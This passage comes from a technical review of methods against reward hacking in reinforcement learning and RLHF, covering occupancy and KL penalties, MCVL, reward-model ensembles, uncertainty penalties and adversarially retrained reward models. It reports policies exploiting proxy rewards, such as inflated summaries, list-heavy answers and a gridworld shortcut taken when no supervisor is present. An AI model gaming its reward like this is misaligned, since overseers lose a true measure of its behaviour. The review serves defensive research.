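Unlike Rank2Reward, ORPO needs only an acceptable policy for comparison, not an expert. Its penalty also grows much faster because it uses the density ratio itself instead of the logarithm. If the trained policy visits a state-action pair 500 times as often as the reference policy, the log ratio d is 6.2, while e^d − 1 is 499.

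Such large numbers made training unstable, and it crashed unless the researchers capped the penalty on any one pair. Raising or lowering the cap tenfold made little difference to the results.

### Results by environment

The experiments used the traffic simulator, a simulated diabetes patient, a pandemic simulator, a gridworld and a language model. In the diabetes task, the policy sets insulin doses and the proxy measures the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. In the pandemic task, it sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. The gridworld agent waters tomatoes but can stand on a sprinkler square from which every tomato looks watered.

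The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one comparing states and the other comparing state-action pairs:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
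| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.5 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.62 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty stopped the collapse that occurred without one. On the insulin and pandemic tasks, the action penalties left the policy about as good as the reference, while the occupancy penalties allowed real improvement. In traffic, the action penalties worked nearly as well as the occupancy penalties. The choice between KL and χ² mattered less than the choice between actions and occupancy, except in the tomato gridworld. KL was slightly better than χ² in the pandemic task.

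The last column shows how much improvement the penalty may have prevented. The best occupancy penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only a fifth in the pandemic task. Stopping unpenalised training at its best point gave −9.18 in the pandemic task, better than any penalty, but finding that point requires knowing the true reward.

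The language model experiment was the only one with a learned proxy, a reward model with 70 million parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true reward. The best χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81. The difference in reliability was clearer. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's, and the χ² runs won between 52 and 54 per cent of the time. Four of the five KL runs were probably similar, since their median was 51.5 per cent, but one hacked the reward and won only 12 per cent.

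An early version of the paper also tested why occupancy works better. The researchers divided their training runs into segments and measured how well each divergence identified the segments with reward hacking, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Occupancy divergence scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the four simulated tasks, and action divergence scored between 0.79 and 0.98.

Choosing the coefficient is harder than these results suggest, because the researchers chose the best ones using the true reward. The early version proposed picking the coefficient at which the divergence drops most sharply. For a KL penalty on state-action occupancy, this rule worked well in traffic but gave −182 thousand on the insulin task, far worse than the reference policy. The later χ² results suggest a simpler rule, since the best coefficient on each simulated task was a fifth of σ_proxy. By the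 formula for λ, that is large enough for the guarantee only if the correlation is at least 0.98, so the penalties that worked best may have been weaker than the guarantee requires.

### Where the guarantee fails

The bound compares the trained policy only with the reference policy, so if the reference is poor, a policy can satisfy the bound and still be poor. The bound also requires the reference policy to visit, at least occasionally, every state the trained policy visits. Otherwise χ² is infinite, whether the new state comes from an exploit or from a better way of doing the task.

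Even full coverage does not ensure that the penalty permits improvement. One of the paper's proofs contains a small example, shown here for r = 0.5. The reference policy experiences these three cases equally often:

| Case | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1, action A | 1 | 1 |
| Situation 1, action B | 0 | −1 |
| Situation 2, no choice | −1 | 0 |

The best policy always chooses A, which scores higher under both rewards. This raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. But χ² is then 2/3, so the penalty is √(0.75 × 2/3), or 0.71, which exceeds the proxy's gain and lowers the penalised objective. Any smaller shift towards A also lowers it, so the optimum is to keep choosing B half the time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every correlation between 0 and 1, and use experiments to show that improvement is often possible.

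Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also found that ORPO's policies visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never reached, which the theory forbids. This happened because the discriminator received too few training steps in each round, and training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. On the pandemic and insulin tasks they found no such pairs, but they could not rule out that the discriminator had missed rare ones.

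They also replaced the bound with an exact worst case. Their policy maximises its return under the least favourable reward that has correlation r with the proxy:

r Δ − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − Δ²),

where Δ is the proxy gain in standard deviations. For the policy in the earlier table, with r = 0.3, the guaranteed change becomes −0.33 instead of −0.51. Policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and remained competitive on true reward. However, designers still have to supply r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

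### Judging an experience by what the agent would learn from it

A single coefficient λ may be unable to separate improvement from hacking. Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward of 10, a much better policy earns 14 at a distance of 4, and a hack earns 40 at a distance of 6. The better policy beats the reference only if λ is below 1, and it beats the hack only if λ is above 13.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked how often this happens. In each of four gridworlds, they trained a reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy on the true reward, then looked for any λ that would rank the true-reward policy first. When they used √χ² and policies that acted at random 5 per cent of the time, such a λ existed in six of ten runs in one gridworld, four in another, three in another and none in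 the last. When they made the policies random in a different way, a suitable λ existed in every run of one gridworld and in no run of the other three.

This test compared finished policies and did not train any with the penalty. The results also depend on the reference. In the tomato gridworld of Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference was a policy trained on the true reward with some random actions added, so a large improvement was possible without going far from it.

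Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. Modification-considering value learning (MCVL) checks each new experience before the agent learns from it. The exploitable signal is the reward that the agent observes, and a reward model fitted to earlier, hack-free experience serves as the safeguard:

1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, store the experience as usual.
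2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps.
3. Run both copies and score them with the current reward model r and value function Q, held fixed: Σ_{t<n} γ^t r(s_t, a_t) + γⁿ Q(s_n, a_n).
4. Store the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high. Otherwise discard it and restart the episode.

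In one gridworld, the agent earns reward by moving a box upwards. The full version adds a button that gives a spurious 5 points, but pressing it repeatedly moves the box down. A copy of the agent trained on the first press learns to keep pressing. The current reward model does not include the 5 points, so the copy scores lower for moving the box down, and the agent discards the experience. In another version, the button does not interfere with moving the box up, so the agent accepts the bonus and learns the best policy. A penalty based on visits alone would treat both buttons as equally unfamiliar.

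MCVL can make this distinction only when the new reward is compatible with what the agent already values. If the 5 points were real and worth moving the box down for, the experience would look exactly the same to the agent, and it would discard an improvement.

### What MCVL achieved and what it assumes

Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each, MCVL performed comparably on the true reward to agents trained on it directly. Without MCVL's check, the same agents hacked the reward they were given. One robot arm, for example, could collect 50 points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps.

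However, much of this success did not require the check. When the researchers froze the reward model after its initial training and let the policy learn from it freely, the results matched true-reward training on five of the seven tasks. The check helped most clearly in a gridworld where a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. There, nine of the ten agents with a frozen reward model did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward, while MCVL matched true-reward training.

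Opryshko and colleagues also tried storing the rejected experiences with a large negative reward, but this worked less well than discarding them. The two copies learned from the penalised examples to avoid the hack, so they no longer behaved differently and the check became less reliable.

MCVL depends on its initial data. For the gridworlds, the researchers supplied a version of each environment without the exploit. Experience from random actions was enough for the robots. Without initial training, MCVL hacked the reward as much as an ordinary agent. It also runs the two copies in the real environment or an accurate model of it. In a tomato-watering task with a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, it worked only because the researchers supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition. On the robots, the checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

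MCVL also guarantees that, if its score is always within ε of the true return, the agent never accepts an experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. But the score has to be accurate even for the copy that has learned the hack, which may visit states unlike any in the reward model's data. With γ = 0.95 and 30 scoring steps, as in most of the gridworlds, an error of 0.1 per step can add up to about 1.6, which allows a loss of about 3.1 in true return even if the value function is perfect. In the supervisor gridworld, increasing the number of supervisors on screen from one to ten, a purely visual change, made the reward model's predictions unreliable and the agent's rejection of hacks less consistent.

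## Subtracting uncertainty from language-model rewards

The KL penalty reduces a language model's reward when the model departs from its reference policy, even if the reward model scores the new response correctly. Developers can instead estimate how reliable each score is and lower only the doubtful ones.

The scores usually come from a reward model r trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is

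σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^{−z}).

A one-point lead means that people prefer the response 73 per cent of the time. Papers on language models often use the term "over-optimisation" when optimising against such a reward model eventually lowers the true reward, as it did in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments.

### Combining several reward models

If separately trained reward models make different errors, a response that exploits one of them will get a high score from that model and lower scores from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward. The table applies them to two invented responses, each scored by four models:

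| Rule | Scores 5, 5, 1, 1 | Scores 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean − λ × variance, with λ = 1 | −1 | 1.75 |

The mean is higher for the response that the models score very differently, because two large overestimates are enough to raise it. The other rules give a higher score to the response that the models score similarly.

The minimum and variance of the models' scores make sense only if the models share a zero point. Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure this, because adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

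Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used five reward models of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Human annotators often disagree, so the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in one version of the experiments.

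They first used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules raised the final true reward by up to about 30 per cent over the average for a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to 75 per cent. Reward hacking still occurred with the mean rule when the labels were noisy, but none occurred with the minimum and variance rules.

In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's minimum and variance rules reduced hacking but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

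They also measured how much the models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only by about 20 per cent under the variance rule. The unpenalised policy had evidently moved towards responses that some of the models overrated, which the variance penalty is meant to prevent.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion later in 2023, using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles built from different ones.

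All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Held-out accuracy therefore gave little indication of how a reward model would behave under optimisation.

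On the same task, best-of-n selection with a single reward model produced better summaries than the original policy 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and to 90 per cent with one whose members were pretrained separately. Reinforcement learning against the separately pretrained ensembles also led to the least reward hacking.

The judge for these results was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Judging with PaLM 2, a general language model, revealed more hacking. A judge trained on the same data as the reward models may share their errors and so miss the exploits.

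The choice of rule mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum performed worse. The flipped labels may explain part of the difference, since they made the models disagree much more from the start.

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies by hand and found five hacks that the ensembles had not prevented:

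- In a helpful-assistant task, about half the answers became lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied passages twice as long from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which removed one way of being wrong.

All the models in each ensemble gave higher scores to these features, so their scores hardly differed. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier research in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimated it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where every model extrapolates in the same wrong direction, and adding more models does not help there. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' average reward is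 biased, training on a growing ensemble converges to the policy that is best for the biased average.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the mean, minimum and variance rules are all versions of one formula. They treat a response's reward as a probability distribution p instead of a single number. An imaginary opponent replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, but must pay β KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The effective reward is the worst that the opponent can achieve:

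r_eff = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[e^{−r/β}].

If β is very large, the opponent can't afford to change anything and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum rule. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E_p[e^{−r/β}] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the effective reward is

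r_eff = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, so designers no longer have to tune λ separately.

With β = 0.5, the first response in the earlier table, with a mean of 3 and a deviation of 2, has an effective reward of 3 − 4 = −1. The second, with a mean of 2 and a deviation of 0.5, has an effective reward of 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. If the reference policy produces both equally often, the best policy for the mean alone produces the first response e² (about 7) times as often as the second. The best policy for the effective reward produces the second about 245 times as often as the first.

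When β is above 1.875, the uncertain response again gets the higher effective reward. A strong KL penalty therefore comes with mild pessimism about the reward, which is reasonable because the policy can't move far towards an exploit. But the two coefficients serve different purposes and, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge, need not be equal.

The Gaussian version can also be too harsh. For the scores 5, 5, 1, 1, the exact formula gives 1.35, while the Gaussian version gives −1, lower than any of the four models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. With five models, however, the variance estimate typically has an error of about 71 per cent. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether λ = 1/(2β) works better in training than a tuned value.

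### What a variance penalty misses and what it punishes

The formula has two weaknesses that better tuning can't remove. The table adds two more invented responses, again with β = 0.5:

| Response | Mean score | Deviation | Effective reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 2 | 0.5 | 1.75 | high |
| Exploit that fools some of the models | 3 | 2 | −1 | low |
| Exploit that fools all of them | 3 | 0.1 | 2.99 | low |
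| Good answer of an unfamiliar kind | 3 | 2 | −1 | high |

The shared error keeps almost all its reward because the models score it similarly. The unfamiliar good answer loses exactly as much as the exploit in the second row. A discriminator also penalises unfamiliar good answers, but it would lower the reward of the shared error once the policy produced it often enough, whereas a variance penalty does not depend on how often the policy gives a response.

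In the list-writing hack, lists made up about 8 per cent of the preference data, so a single list was not an unusual response, but the policy wrote them half the time. A method that scores each response separately may not penalise any of these lists, whereas comparing the two frequencies would reveal the change immediately.

### Measuring novelty instead of disagreement

Some errors occur far from the data, and developers can measure that distance directly. Yu and colleagues' penalty, described in the opening section, is a network's error in reproducing the reward model's internal features. This error can be large even where every reward model in an ensemble would agree.

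They trained this network only on responses to GSM8K problems, then also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). In each cell, the first figure is the peak accuracy and the second is the accuracy at 512 samples:

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
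| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On the two harder tests, the penalty worked best without the reward model. Used alone, it selects the response that looks most typical, regardless of whether it is correct. Its success on BIG-Bench Hard therefore mainly shows how misleading the reward model's scores had become, and subtracting uncertainty from them could correct only part of the error.

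One of the paper's examples suggests that formatting explains some of the improvement. The prompt required a final line giving the answer in a set format. A long, wrong solution without that line ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model alone, but 996th with the penalty. For another problem, a short, correct solution with the line rose from 976th to first. Typical responses probably followed the instruction, so the penalty favoured responses that did too.

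The novelty signal's quality depended on which features the network learned to reproduce. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, the standard approach in exploration research, accuracy at 512 samples fell from 81.0 to 74.9 per cent at the best setting. A more powerful predictor also did worse, because it could reproduce the features of unusual responses too, so those responses no longer stood out.

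In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model to keep only the information that helps predict people's preferences. They then measured how far each response lay from the starting policy's responses in the resulting space, taking account of how much each feature normally varies. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as hacks consistently appeared as outliers, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to the starting policy's. Miao and colleagues subtract a penalty for this distance from the reward during training.

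The finding is encouraging because it suggests that a policy can improve without becoming an outlier in this space. But that depends on the improvements being familiar. A good response that used features absent from the starting policy's answers could still look like a hack.

### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

A penalty based on σ² is sensitive to errors in σ. If the estimate of σ is twice the true value, the penalty is four times as large as it should be. *RewardUQ* (2026) systematically compares ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, including ensembles that share one language model and differ only in a small final network.

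Each method gives a range for a response's reward, and the researchers convert the ranges for two responses into a range for the probability that people prefer one to the other. If one response scores 1 ± 0.5 and another 0 ± 0.5, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 73 per cent, with a range from 50 per cent (if the true scores are equal) to 88 per cent (if they differ by 2). The estimates are well calibrated if people choose the first response about 73 per cent of the time when the prediction is 73 per cent, and the actual rates fall within the predicted ranges.

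A method could pass the test on ranges by making all of them extremely wide. The main ranking in *RewardUQ* therefore uses a combined score that adds credit for correct predictions whose reward ranges do not overlap and subtracts credit for wrong ones. The reward model's size and starting weights affected this score the most. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which started from general pretrained models, would have done better with models already tuned for scoring responses.

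These tests use stored comparisons and do not train a policy against the estimates. Good calibration on stored comparisons helps choose which responses people should label next, but it can't show that the estimates will stay reliable once a policy learns to exploit errors. The 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues looked almost the same on held-out data but diverged under optimisation, and uncertainty estimates could diverge in the same way.

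### Conservative training followed by online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious first stage of training made the next stage less safe. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy on stored comparisons without a separate reward model. A coefficient β controls how close the policy stays to its reference. They then trained each resulting policy online against the average score of three smaller reward models and measured true reward as accuracy on GSM8K.

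| β in the first stage | Hacking damage | Disagreement among the reward models | Distance from their training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.175 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | between the two |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.163 |

The damage is the total amount by which the learned reward exceeded the true reward over the run, with each reward divided by its starting value. Both the damage and the disagreement among the reward models rose with β.

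The evidence is weak. The study tested only three settings, and three numbers come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. The strength of the KL penalty in the online stage also depended on β, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the first stage.

The measure of damage also has a problem. For most of training, the learned reward was below the true reward on this scale, and in the run with the lowest β the difference reached about minus 3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide by a tiny constant. The recorded damage for that run would also be misleadingly small, because the total leaves out negative differences.

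The proposed explanation is also inconsistent. The paper's conclusion attributes the hacking to responses that moved out of the reward models' training distribution. But a figure caption says that responses from the more conservative policies were closer to that distribution, as the distances in the table also show. Sahoo and colleagues also argue that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, but the measured variety was almost identical in all three settings.

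The experiment is therefore a reason to test the assumption that conservative training makes later online training safer, but it does not show that conservative training makes it less safe. If the disagreement did rise while the distance fell, a penalty based on one of these measures of uncertainty could miss what the other detects.

### Adding uncertainty to the reward

So far, the reward model has stayed fixed while the policy trained. If developers can collect new comparisons, they may have reason to add uncertainty to the reward instead of subtracting it. A policy that avoids responses the reward model is uncertain about produces none of them for people to label, so the reward model never learns whether they are good.

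Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, study RLHF training in rounds. Each round fits a reward model to the comparisons collected so far, improves the policy, and samples new pairs of responses for labelling. Without an exploration bonus, a good response that the policy almost never gives is unlikely to appear in any pair.

Earlier researchers tried to encourage exploration by fitting a reward model with a bonus for making the best achievable score high. Li and colleagues proved that this doesn't work as intended. The achievable score includes the KL penalty, so the highest values go to responses that the reference policy already gives. With the usual KL penalty, the bonus leaves the policy unchanged, and with several other measures of distance it pulls the policy back towards the reference. Some of the earlier methods worked in practice only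 because their code used approximations that removed the problem.

The General Exploratory Bonus corrects this. In its simplest form, it adds the following term to the training objective:

κ E_ref[−π(y|x)].

The average is over the reference policy's responses, and κ sets the strength of the bonus. The term lowers the probability of each response in proportion to how often the reference policy gives it. This shifts probability to rarer responses, so the next round of labels covers more of them. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the term only to responses that lost a comparison, so that it doesn't reduce the probability of good ones.

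The improvement was small on ordinary prompts. With the usual KL penalty and a reward model in place of human annotators, one language model's win rate against its starting version rose from 78.4 per cent to between 79.7 and 81.0 per cent, depending on the form of the bonus. Standard measures of variety in wording barely changed.

The bonus helped more on mathematics problems chosen because the starting model seldom solved them. The researchers removed every problem that it could solve in two attempts, which left 12,000, and used an automatic check to label the answers. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

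| Test | DPO without a bonus | With a bonus (three forms) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

The automatic check matters here because it could correct the policy whenever an unusual answer was wrong. The experiment shows that exploration helps when feedback is reliable, but it doesn't test the same bonus with a reward model that overrates unusual answers.

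### When to subtract and when to add

Hahami and colleagues derived the optimistic counterpart of their own formula:

r_opt = μ + σ²/(2β).

With β = 0.5, the response with a mean of 3 and a deviation of 2 now gets 7, and the one with a mean of 2 and a deviation of 0.5 gets 2.25. The first response's uncertainty, which previously lowered its reward to −1, now raises it far above the second's.

Whether to add or subtract uncertainty depends on whether anyone will check the response and use the result. If people will label it and developers will retrain the reward model, a mistaken bonus uses up some labels but helps correct the error. The visit-count prior in MURAL is optimistic for the same reason, since each visit adds a label. If the reward model stays fixed, the bonus rewards the policy for finding errors that nothing will correct. Best-of-n selection for a user clearly calls for subtraction,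 because the user receives the chosen response immediately.

Many projects could use an optimistic policy to generate responses for labelling and a pessimistic one to answer users, training both on the same comparisons. Optimism can still fail when labels are available, because a persuasive wrong answer can fool people, and the new label then reinforces the error. It is also unsuitable for an agent whose trial actions could cause harm before anyone has checked them.

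### Penalising only the most doubtful samples

One compromise is to penalise only the responses with the least reliable scores. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that generate images from text. One generator rewarded for rendering words legibly learned to produce readable text in noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. A KL penalty on every image can prevent this, but it also discourages images that are better than the reference policy's.

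GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the most uncertain 10 per cent of images in each batch. It measures uncertainty by comparing an image's rank under the training reward with its average rank under two other reward models that the generator does not train on. If an image outranks 95 per cent of the batch on the training reward but only 40 per cent, on average, on the other two, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. An image that the training reward ranks lower than the others do gets a negative value, so the method targets only images that the training reward overrates.

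He and colleagues report that penalising this small share was enough to prevent reward hacking and, unlike a penalty on every image, did not slow learning. They also periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one, so that the penalty does not keep pulling the generator back to its original level. In addition, they give extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of the batch. In a small demonstration with several separate regions of high reward, the full method found all of them, including one that the reference policy almost never reached. A strong KL penalty on every sample prevented the reward from rising, and a weak one let the generator collapse onto a few regions.

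In that demonstration, the extra credit for variety was enough on its own to find all the regions, so the result gives limited support to the selective penalty. The penalty also relies on the two additional reward models to detect problems. If they share the training reward's bias towards, say, oversaturated colours, images with such colours will not be penalised, and the flaw will enter the reference with the next copy of the policy.

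## Retraining reward models against the policy's own outputs

GARDO and the ensemble methods leave the reward model's errors in place and try to keep the policy away from them. Developers can instead correct the reward model during training by retraining it on the policy's current outputs. VICE did this on robots in 2018, but it labelled every output a failure, including the successes. Recent systems for music, video and text also need a way to decide which of the policy's outputs deserve a lower reward, and they seldom rely on a person to do it.

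### Marking down every output

In live accompaniment, a model has to choose each chord before it receives the melody note the chord will accompany. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on existing songs and then with reinforcement learning. The learned reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody. The policy exploited it by repeating a few simple chords that scored well.

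Their remedy adds GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), to the learned one. The discriminator trains on human chord sequences as positives and on all the policy's sequences as negatives. It never receives the melody, so it measures only whether the chords resemble human ones. It can easily detect endless repetition, and chords that look human but ignore the melody lose the learned reward.

If the discriminator learns too fast, every output gets almost no reward and the policy has no signal to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore updated the discriminator once every five policy updates for the first 200 policy updates. After that, they updated it only when its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeded 1. A reward of 1 corresponds to a discriminator output of D = 0.63, so the discriminator stays fixed until it rates the policy's chords as more likely human than not. They updated it only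 27 times during the remaining 800 policy updates.

They also used label smoothing of 0.1 to limit overfitting. In its usual form, this changes the targets from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, which changes the optimal output from D to 0.05 + 0.9D. The reward then stays between about 0.05 and 3, whereas without smoothing it has no upper limit.

In the table, harmony is the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns in a set of songs. The last two columns cover a collection that the researchers kept out of training:

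| System | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| Learned reward, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Learned reward and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

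The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The versions with and without it both had a weak KL penalty, which evidently wasn't enough on its own. Over three training runs, the gain in diversity was several times the variation between runs, but the gain in harmony was about equal to that variation. The diversity score relies on the reward model's chord encoder, so it may miss differences that the encoder doesn't represent. All of these figures are for policies after 1,000 updates, so they don't show how much longer training could have continued.

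Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which, and they were the only raters. They gave the new system the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control. One player complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But besides lacking the discriminator, ReaLchords had less training data and no bonus for varied actions, and nobody played with a version that lacked only the discriminator. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how much of the improvement came from the discriminator, although the two systems without one scored about the same on the test songs.

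The blanket label does harm if its weight is too high. When the researchers doubled the weight of the discriminator's reward, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity did not rise.

### Holding a retrained reward close to real video

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) also ranks everything the policy makes below real examples, but adds several ties to real data. The policy is a video generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The reward model takes the generator's internal version of the half-finished video as input, so the video doesn't have to be decoded. This makes reward hacking very fast, because the reward's gradient passes straight into the generator. With a fixed reward model and no other constraint, the reward came close to its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur by training step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

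CoRe retrains the reward model on new samples before each generator update. With r for the reward model's raw score, the loss is

log(1 + e^{r(generated) − r(good)}) + ½ log(1 + e^{r(poor) − r(good)}),

where "good" and "poor" are real videos from a set of preference pairs. The first term places every generated video below the good real one, whatever its quality. With that term alone, the reward model could succeed by detecting irrelevant signs that a video is artificial. The other term also makes it rank real videos by quality.

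Three more anchors act on the generator:

- **A relative target.** The generator gains from a higher score only until it equals the score of the matching real video. It had already reached that level on 44 per cent of its updates.
- **A feature anchor.** An extra loss pulls the generated video's internal features towards those of the matching real video.
- **Ordinary training.** The generator keeps practising its original task, removing noise from real videos.

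Su and colleagues also retrained the reward model without the relative target and the feature anchor, using a fixed target score instead. The table uses figures from the paper's appendix. VBench is a benchmark for generated video, and the average covers six of its measures:

| Training | Generator updates | Motion | Image quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0 | 68 | 68 | 81.4 |
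| Retrained reward, fixed target | 100 | 90 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Retrained reward, fixed target | 200 | 78 | 66 | 82.7 |
| Retrained reward, fixed target | 550 | 19 | 63 | 73.4 |
| CoRe | about 200 | 82–85 | 61–62 | 81.0–81.4 |

Retraining alone briefly improved the videos, then made them nearly static. Static videos score well on measures of consistency between frames, so someone who tracked only those measures would have seen an improvement.

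How much the anchors help is less clear. In runs from the same starting point, the motion score was 57 with the fixed target, 69 with the relative target, and 82 to 85 when the feature anchor was added to the relative target. This is good evidence that the anchors keep the generator from drifting towards static video over 100 updates. However, the appendix and the main text give figures for CoRe that don't match. In the appendix, CoRe's average is no higher than the original generator's, with more motion but poorer images. The main text reports an average of 84.1 and a rise in the overall VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92. CoRe's run also ended at a point where the fixed-target version had not yet collapsed, so it can't show whether the anchors prevent a later collapse.

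The reward may contribute little. Under CoRe, the reward model gives real and generated videos nearly the same score, about 0.55, and much of the change in motion comes from copying the real video's features.

### Choosing which outputs to mark down

Marking down every policy output suits accompaniment and video better than tasks where the policy should surpass its examples. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) mark down only responses that are probably bad. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a second policy to search for responses that the reward model under test scores above a typical response but another reward model scores very low. The researchers keep only cases where the disagreement is far outside the normal range.

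Each selected response becomes the rejected response in a new training pair, and an ordinary response with an above-average score becomes the preferred one. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model. They then repeat the search against the new model.

Humans don't check these labels, so the method depends on extreme disagreement indicating poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this using a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. Uncertainty had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among responses from the search. This supports acting on uncertainty only when it is extreme, rather than subtracting a little from every response's reward.

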